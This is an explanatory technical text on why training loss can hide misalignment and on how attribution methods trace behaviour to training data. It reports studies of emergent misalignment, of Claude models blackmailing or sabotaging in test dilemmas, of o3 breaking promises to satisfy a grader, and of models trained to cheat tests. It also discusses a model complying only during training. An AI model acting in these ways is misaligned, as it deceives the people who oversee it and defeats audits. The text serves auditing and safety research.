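Fine-tuning compares a model's output with the targets only on the training prompts, so different changes to the model can lower the loss by the same amount. If every training example gives risky financial advice, the model could learn to give bad advice about money or about everything. Either would make the training responses more likely. The broader change is the emergent misalignment described earlier.

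Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, as judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights achieves a low loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed.

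A toy calculation shows how efficiency can favour the general solution. Imagine a model with one internal feature for harmful advice in general, which has a strength of 3 on the training prompts, and one for harmful financial advice, which has a strength of 1. Training adjusts a weight on each feature, $w_g$ and $w_f$, until

$$3w_g+w_f=3$$

The purely narrow solution is $w_g=0$ and $w_f=3$. The purely general one is $w_g=1$ and $w_f=0$, which fits the data equally well with a third of the change. With a squared-error loss and both weights starting at zero, gradient descent reaches $w_g=0.9$ and $w_f=0.3$, the smallest change that fits. If a user asks about something other than money, the financial feature is inactive, but the general one still contributes $3\times0.9=2.7$, or 90% of the trained effect, on a subject that none of the examples covered.

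To find a training schedule that led to a better solution, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. Across most of their model and dataset combinations, broad misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell.

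In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), broad misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The two results are compatible, because if misalignment depends on the logarithm of the loss, a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 matters as much as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5. An auditor could therefore see almost no change in the losses while the model's behaviour on other subjects was still changing quickly.

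However, narrow training does not always produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this fast recovery depended largely on response length. When lengths were equalised, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. An auditor who took the fast recovery as evidence that the model had no remaining tendency to misbehave would have been misled by a difference in response length.

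### Memorised examples

A model can also reach a low loss by memorising the wording of an example. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* using mathematical problems, where a model can reach the right answer by steps that differ from the solution in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of problems, GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Several models became almost perfect on the training problems but differed widely in accuracy on new ones.

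The difference depended on whether a model could solve the training problems in its own way before it began to copy the given solutions. Kang and colleagues treat an example as memorised once the perplexity of its target solution falls to a threshold $p$. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. They then define the example's pre-memorisation accuracy after epoch $m$ as

$$\min\left\{\max_{m'\le m}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{m'}\cdot\mathbb{1}\!\left[e^{L_{m'}}>p\right]\right),\ \mathrm{Acc}_m\right\}$$

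where $\mathrm{Acc}_{m'}$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct after epoch $m'$. In words, it is the best accuracy that the model reached before memorising the solution, unless its current accuracy is lower.

Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and the perplexity of each of two solutions falls from 1.6 to 1.4 to 1.1 over three epochs, which gives both the same losses of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.10. The model's accuracy is 30%, then 60%, then 100% on the first problem, and 0%, then 10%, then 100% on the second. Despite the identical losses, pre-memorisation accuracy is 60% on the first problem and only 10% on the second.

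Averaged over the training set, this measure closely matched accuracy on new problems, explaining between 88% and 97% of the variation across training runs and checkpoints, depending on the model and dataset. The measure was also useful for individual examples. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with "First" or "We know that", accuracy on the training problems fell, and it fell much more on those with low pre-memorisation accuracy. The model had apparently learned to recite many of those solutions without learning to solve the problems.

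An auditor could try something similar with refusals by sampling responses at each checkpoint. If a model refuses a request in its own words while the loss on the demonstration is still fairly high, it has probably learned more than the wording. If it refuses only once it can reproduce the demonstration, a rephrased request might still get a harmful answer. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, though, and set the threshold by comparing a few training runs with those runs' results on test problems. An auditor would need similar results for refusals before trusting a threshold. Memorisation should be less of a problem when alignment training lasts only one epoch.

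A model can lower its training loss by memorising examples without learning the general task at all. In another experiment by Bruijns and colleagues, small models had to work out from four examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, the training loss kept falling, but only 22 of 100 models reached 90% accuracy on new sequences. When one task was much more common at the start, all 100 generalised.

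### Good examples with bad effects elsewhere

A model may fit an example for the right reason and still apply the lesson where it does harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) wrote training examples that were appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models where the same behaviour would be wrong. One set of examples recommended choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, and the matching test used questions about people, including fairness at work. A second set recommended keeping or sharing research data, and the test questions were about the private data of app users. A third set contained factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, and the test questions were about human safety.

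Each set had about 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the few training examples that a judge model labeled misaligned, then fine-tuned four models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the matching test before and after training.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
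| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

On gender equality, the rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Yet the same models gave misaligned answers at most 1.8% of the time on a standard test for emergent misalignment, so someone who ran only general safety tests could easily have missed the change.

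The loss would have looked reassuring too. Averaged over the four models, it fell from 3.99 to 0.94 on the training responses, so the typical probability of a target token rose from about 2% to 39%. The high starting loss might have drawn an auditor's attention, but the examples would have seemed harmless.

Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities in how the models represent the two kinds of question. If a prompt has the hidden state $h$ and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, the output changes by $h\Delta W$. Two prompts with similar hidden states therefore get similar changes, even if one is about cattle and the other about job applicants. The researchers tested this by making the training prompts' hidden states less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. In most cases this substantially reduced misalignment, although the average training loss ended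 higher, at 1.32 instead of 0.94.

The problem also occurs with examples that weren't written to produce it. In Dolly, an existing dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, the researchers found 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these questions made models more likely to give unfair answers to similar questions about groups of people, such as which kinds of applicant to avoid if you don't want to hire someone unreliable. Training on 391 random examples from the same dataset had a smaller effect.

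The third premise could be true of every one of these examples. None had to overcome a pretrained disposition towards sexism or carelessness with private data, since the models rarely showed either before training. The harm came from how the models generalized what they learned. To find it, an auditor would have to think of the setting in which the learned behavior becomes harmful, and could then test the model there directly. Knowing the setting would also help fix the problem. Adding 50 suitable examples about user privacy brought the rate of privacy failures back to roughly its original level, whereas adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it.

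### Training on cases like the test

More realistic evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which the model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always turned down the unethical option, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant made the same choice as in the first set but explained it better, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

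However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

In a different dataset, users faced the ethical problem and the assistant advised them. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on an automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate was 19%.

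Kutasov and colleagues report behaviour rather than losses, but a rough calculation shows how little the loss might have revealed. They describe the responses in the weakest dataset as on-policy, meaning the model itself produced them, so most would have had a fairly low loss from the start. A model that turns down the unethical option 78% of the time has a loss of $-\ln 0.78$, or 0.25 nats, on that decision. If the decision comes at a single point in a 1,000-token response, it adds 0.00025 nats to the average. A tendency to misbehave in more than a fifth of such dilemmas would be almost impossible to detect from the example's average loss.

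The original problem may have been even harder to detect from training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its alignment data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers conclude that this data did not cover dilemmas in which the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI changed the pretrained expectation and significantly lowered the rate of misbehavior, even though none of the stories were written to target these dilemmas.

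If this explanation is right, Claude 4 had a pretrained disposition that conflicted with what its developers wanted, but its alignment training included few if any examples on which the conflict could raise the loss. Recording the loss on every chat example would therefore not have revealed the conflict.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can succeed by learning what its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model gives the same answers and has the same success rate as a model that learned what the developers want.

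To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader by fine-tuning copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how an AI had behaved, so the models had no examples to imitate.

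The researchers applied this to an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
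|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint much more honest than the early one. But its honesty depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader, and in that condition the leadership supposedly preferred finishing the task.

More neutral experiments support this interpretation. Højmark and colleagues used documents that gave the grader and other authorities opposite preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference, on average over 14 programming tests. When the documents gave opposite preferences to users and the leadership, or to either of them and European law, the side the models followed changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints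 had simply absorbed all the documents better, those comparisons should have changed more too.

The method also detected a difference between original models and versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

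The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also worked reliably only after extensive adjustments to the documents and training, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

### Compliance only during training

The same problem would arise with a model that complied only because it was being trained. The loss on a demonstration depends only on how the model responds to the training prompt. Suppose one model always refuses to help with fraud, while a second refuses only when a prompt resembles its training data. If both give the same probabilities to the responses in the training set, their losses are equal on every example, however differently they behave with real users.

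In supervised fine-tuning, the developers choose the target text, so training pushes the model towards the intended response, whatever it would have written. This may also affect its responses to other prompts, as it did in the context-confusion experiments, and change how the second model behaves with real users. Reinforcement learning gives less protection, because the model writes the answers that training rewards. If it already gives the rewarded answer every time, the prompt contributes no reward-driven update. The model would have an early learned step, a high success rate and no forgetting events. By the proposal's criteria, it would look like a model with nothing to correct, and the training would do little to change its behaviour elsewhere.

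This requires the model to distinguish training from ordinary use. If it sometimes failed, it would occasionally give the wrong answer during training, and repeated sampling of the same prompts might expose this. Its written reasoning might also reveal what it is doing. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of the o3 checkpoints' transcripts. But a model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it, and an auditor who saw only a few wrong answers could easily attribute them to sampling noise.

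## How influence functions and other attribution methods work

Training-data attribution estimates which other training examples raised or lowered a model's loss on a given example. A loss trajectory records only how well the model fitted that example at each checkpoint. If a model learned a refusal slowly, attribution could help an auditor find out whether few other examples lowered the loss on that refusal or many raised it.

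### The effect of one training step

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. In its simplest form, a training step on example $z$ subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, from the weights. The loss on another example $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\ell(z')\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$$

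where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients are (3, 1) for $z$ and (−1, 2) for $z'$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −3 + 2 = −1, so a gradient descent step on $z$ raises the loss on $z'$ by about 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3, which adds about 0.3 to the loss on $z'$, and lowers the second by 0.1, which subtracts about 0.2. It also lowers the loss on $z$ by about 1.

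The approximation assumes that the loss changes linearly over each step, so it needs small steps to be accurate. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

Adding up the steps gives the whole loss trajectory:

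$$\ell_T(z')-\ell_0(z')\approx-\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_t(z_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_t(z')$$

Here $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$, and the subscripts on $\ell$ mark the weights at that point. Suppose the loss on a refusal falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. If helpful steps removed 0.25 and harmful ones added 0.05, little in the dataset had much effect on the refusal. If helpful steps removed 3.0 and harmful ones added 2.8, this would be a case of the zero-sum learning described earlier, and the auditor could read the examples that raised the loss most.

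Neither sum explains why the loss started at 2.0. A pretrained disposition affects alignment training through the starting weights, and the text that produced it isn't in the alignment data. Attribution over that data can therefore find examples that compete with the refusal, but finding the source of the disposition requires attributing the starting loss to pretraining text.

### TracIn and self-influence

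Garima and colleagues call their method TracIn. It collects all the terms in the sum that come from one training example. They call examples that lowered the loss on $z'$ proponents and those that raised it opponents. Since replaying every step is impractical, the usual version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z')$$

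where $w_i$ is the set of weights at checkpoint $i$. The cost is one gradient per example per checkpoint. For 100,000 alignment examples and five checkpoints, that is 500,000 gradients, plus five for each example the auditor wants to explain. There is no retraining, but the gradients of a large model take up a lot of storage, so researchers often compress them or use only some of the layers. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, so the gradients need a matching adjustment.

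Attribution scores depend on which checkpoints are used, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full trace better than the last one did. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. A refusal example that the model learned in the first hundred steps could then get almost no credit, even if much of the model's refusal behavior came from it.

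An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\rVert^2$$

Computing self-influence takes only one gradient per example per checkpoint, with no comparisons between examples. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest, then ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% of this ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top 20% of a ranking by influence functions contained less than half.

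Their CIFAR-10 test used only the network's last layer, where self-influence is closely related to a score from the section on classifiers. The gradient of a last-layer weight matrix is the prediction error, $p-y$, multiplied by the layer's input, $h$. Its squared length is therefore

$$\lVert p-y\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The first factor is the square of the error length, and EL2N averages that length over training runs. So last-layer self-influence, like EL2N, doesn't show an auditor why an example is unusual.

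### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how training on slightly different data would have changed a model, whereas TracIn attributes the changes in loss during an actual training run to individual training examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta+\Delta$, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

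$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

For a small move, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)$ is approximately $H\Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Ignoring the very small terms that contain both $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ leaves

$$H\Delta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

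Multiplying this change in the weights by the gradient of $z'$ gives the effect on its loss, per unit of extra weight:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss on $z'$, which is the opposite of TracIn's sign convention. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so it changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-\mathcal I(z,z')/n$.

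The inverse Hessian can reverse the conclusion from a single training step. The gradients are again (3, 1) for $z$ and (−1, 2) for $z'$. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing the gradient of $z$ by the curvatures gives (0.75, 2), and the dot product of this with the gradient of $z'$ is 3.25. The influence is −3.25, so $z$ helps with $z'$, even though a single step on $z$ raised the loss on $z'$. With 1,000 training examples, removing $z$ would raise that loss by about 0.003.

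The reversal happens because the loss on the other training examples rises steeply when the first weight moves, so retraining changes that weight very little. The second weight can move further without raising that loss much. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples to removing $z$.

In one demonstration that resembles a small audit, they trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, influence functions ranked the four remaining children as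 the most influential training examples, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

Koh and Liang also compared self-influence with training loss. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first. This is some evidence that an auditor could find bad labels sooner by sorting by self-influence instead of loss, at least for a simple model.

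Like the validation loss in Gao and colleagues' work, though, self-influence is better at finding isolated exceptions than conflicts with pretraining. Removing one of 5,000 consistent refusals from the training data changes little, so each could have low self-influence even if together they had overturned a strong pretrained tendency.

Garima and colleagues raise a related objection to influence functions in general. If a dataset contains two copies of an influential example, deleting either one may have no effect, even though together they matter a great deal. TracIn assigns influence to both copies. An auditor who wants to know what taught a model to refuse should therefore add up the scores of similar examples before deciding that none of them mattered.

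### EK-FAC and the step to large language models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about $4.9\times10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion weights. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating $H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$ iteratively, once for each $z'$. They then take the dot product of this estimate with every training gradient. The method was still too slow for large language models.

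EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the computation needed to invert the Hessian. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and ignores curvature that involves weights from different layers. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two small matrices, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then uses real gradients to correct the amount of curvature in each direction these matrices give. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small ones have 2 million in total.

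The influence is then a sum over layers. *Usable XAI* (2024), which applied the method to models with up to 13 billion parameters, uses the following form, apart from the sign:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')\approx-\sum_{l}\nabla_l L(z')^{\top}\bigl(\hat G_l+\lambda_l I\bigr)^{-1}\nabla_l L(z)$$

Here $\hat G_l$ is the approximate curvature of layer $l$, and $\lambda_l$ is a damping constant that prevents division by values close to zero. Damping can change the scores a lot. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of the average curvature, the influence in the two-weight example shrinks from −3.25 to −2.05.

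Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC with that level of damping in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They applied it to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had only reached a few hundred million parameters. They looked for the pretraining passages that would most increase the probability of particular responses, such as an AI assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down.

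The influential passages became more abstract as the models grew. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, the top passages for the shutdown response in the smallest model shared strings of words with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. In the largest model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI. For a mathematical word problem, the top passage in the smallest model merely shared the word "clip", while the one in the largest explained how to solve a similar problem. When the researchers translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the original influenced the translations much more strongly in larger models.

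A small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage had enough to suggest that the model was reciting it. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but for particular responses it was often concentrated in some of them. The bottom and top layers captured detailed wording, while the middle layers captured more abstract themes. This difference between layers might help an auditor tell whether high loss comes from unfamiliar wording or from a disposition against the content, but Grosse and colleagues did not test that use.

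Grosse and colleagues' method comes closer than applying TracIn to alignment data to finding where a pretrained disposition came from. They caution, though, that because they analysed pretrained models, the scores concern how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire", not why the finished assistant chose it. The four models were also smaller than the one behind the assistant whose responses they studied, and the pattern of influence varied with model size.

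*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in more than one stage. In a test on a very small language model, leaving out the attention layers lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this loss as acceptable given the savings in a large model.

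### TRAK and the retraining test

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, simplify the problem by treating the trained network as a much smaller logistic regression. The model's output for an example is $f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Multiplying the gradient of $f$ by a random matrix $P$ compresses it to $k$ numbers, $\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z)$. The influence of every training example on $z'$ is then

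$$\tau(z')=\phi(z')^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

The matrix $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples. The matrix $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$ replaces the inverse Hessian and has only $k$ rows and columns. $Q$ multiplies each training example's score by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, so examples that the model already fits well count for less. The factor is 0.98 when $p$ is 0.02 and falls to 0.1 if training raises $p$ to 0.9.

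In TRAK, Park and colleagues average the calculation over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then shrink the scores towards zero, which removes the smallest. This requires training those models and computing a gradient for every example in each. A more direct method, datamodels, trains thousands of models on different subsets and fits the scores to the results. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

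In the setting analysed in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), compressing a gradient from $d$ numbers to $k$ can shrink an influential example's score to about $k/d$ of its uncompressed value. The score may then be no larger than that of an unrelated example.

Park and colleagues measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
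2. Predict the model's output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the actual output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. This is a much stronger test than checking whether the top examples look relevant, because an example can resemble $z'$ without having affected the model's answer to it.

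### What the estimates mean in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between their estimates and the results of actual retraining on a network that hadn't converged, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and they checked only the 100 most influential examples. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

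In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues replied that a neural network's influence estimates don't match the effect researchers had been testing them against, which was that of removing an example and retraining from scratch. They argued that the estimates come much closer to the effect of adjusting the trained model to fit that example less well, while penalising changes to its other predictions and its weights. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this second effect. An auditor can still learn from such an estimate how an example is connected to the model's present behaviour, but should not treat it as a forecast of what the model would do if trained without the example.

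In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights need not match a change in its behaviour. More accurate calculation can address the first two problems but not the last.

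Influence can also change sign during training. Suppose the assistant refuses to help someone pick a neighbour's lock in one alignment example, and explains how to open the user's own jammed lock in another. Early on, both examples might train the model to answer in the style of an assistant. If their gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −2), a step on the refusal with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on the explanation by about 0.4. Once the model has learned the shared style, the gradients might be (0.2, 1) and (0.1, −2), and a step on the refusal at the same learning rate raises the loss on the explanation by about 0.2.

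Summing the scores from the two steps makes the refusal a proponent of the explanation, even though training on the refusal is raising the explanation's loss by the end. Garima and colleagues found that different checkpoints contain different information. The mislabelled images with high self-influence included more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks at the 150th. Keeping the scores for each checkpoint separate, instead of storing only their sum, would let the auditor see which training data was raising a slow example's loss during the period when that loss stopped falling.

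### Calculating the influence through the whole run

TracIn counts the immediate effect of each step, but a step also changes the weights from which every later step begins. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, include these later effects. They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is absent. Their method then works backwards from the final model through every training step to calculate how the result $f$ would respond to a small change in each weight. The prediction for a different dataset is

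$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i (w_i-1)\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ means that every example has a weight of 1. There is no need to assume convergence or to approximate a Hessian. The remaining error comes from treating the effect of a larger change in the data as a straight line.

They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, versus about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. This answers much of the doubt about language models by showing that influence on a model's loss is predictable when the calculation is accurate enough.

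In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a library of attribution software and compare four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, attributed its loss on 50 test passages, and checked the scores against 400 retrained models.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.983 |
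| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the gradients and approximate curvature of one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses one checkpoint with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Part of the gap may come from the kind of prediction required. MAGIC predicts how one training run would have turned out, with the random seed and the order of the data held fixed. Park and colleagues averaged five retrained models for each subset, which removes much of the variation between runs. An auditor usually has a specific model to explain, so the fixed-seed test is probably more relevant.

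Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later tested MAGIC in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. It scored 0.995 on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing a large category of alignment data.

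The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Explaining one example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 500 slow examples separately would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to reduce this by measuring combinations of examples and reconstructing the individual scores. With 50 calculations for 500 examples, their best method for predicting the results of retraining scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model. With 100 calculations, it scored 0.45 and 0.55.

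An auditor who doesn't need a separate answer for each example can use less computation. One calculation gives the exact influence of training data on any weighted sum of losses, so a single run could identify the data that held back a group of refusals the model was slow to learn. The auditor would have to choose the group well, because the average could hide opposite effects on different refusals.

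MAGIC also requires the training code, the data and intermediate states of the run, which outside auditors often lack. It works only if small changes in the data weights have predictable effects, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom report that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps usually fixes this, so alignment training, which begins from a pretrained model, should meet this requirement.

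Quirke and colleagues also tested removing tokens chosen by their scores, which is closer to how an auditor would use the scores than random removal is. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biological hazards, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. Scores for individual tokens would suit alignment examples well, since the conflict in a refusal may affect only its first few words.

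Most of these tests predict a loss, but an auditor may care about behaviour that no fixed text captures, such as flattery. To study such behaviour, Quirke and colleagues sample several responses, have a judge model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and attribute a reinforcement-learning loss based on those scores. This partly answers Li, Zhao and colleagues' objection about behaviour. "Tracing misaligned behaviour to training examples" covers results from this and similar methods.

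### How far the methods agree

Auditors of large models will often be able to run only the methods that need less compute, so it matters whether these give similar answers. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 of them in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026). Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used embeddings from a separate model, and three used overlap in wording. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models with LoRA on each of five datasets, giving 35 models, and compared the methods on 1,000 training documents per model.

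Methods agreed moderately well when they used the same kind of information, but only weakly otherwise. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Across kinds, only the pairings of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65%. The pattern was similar for all the models.

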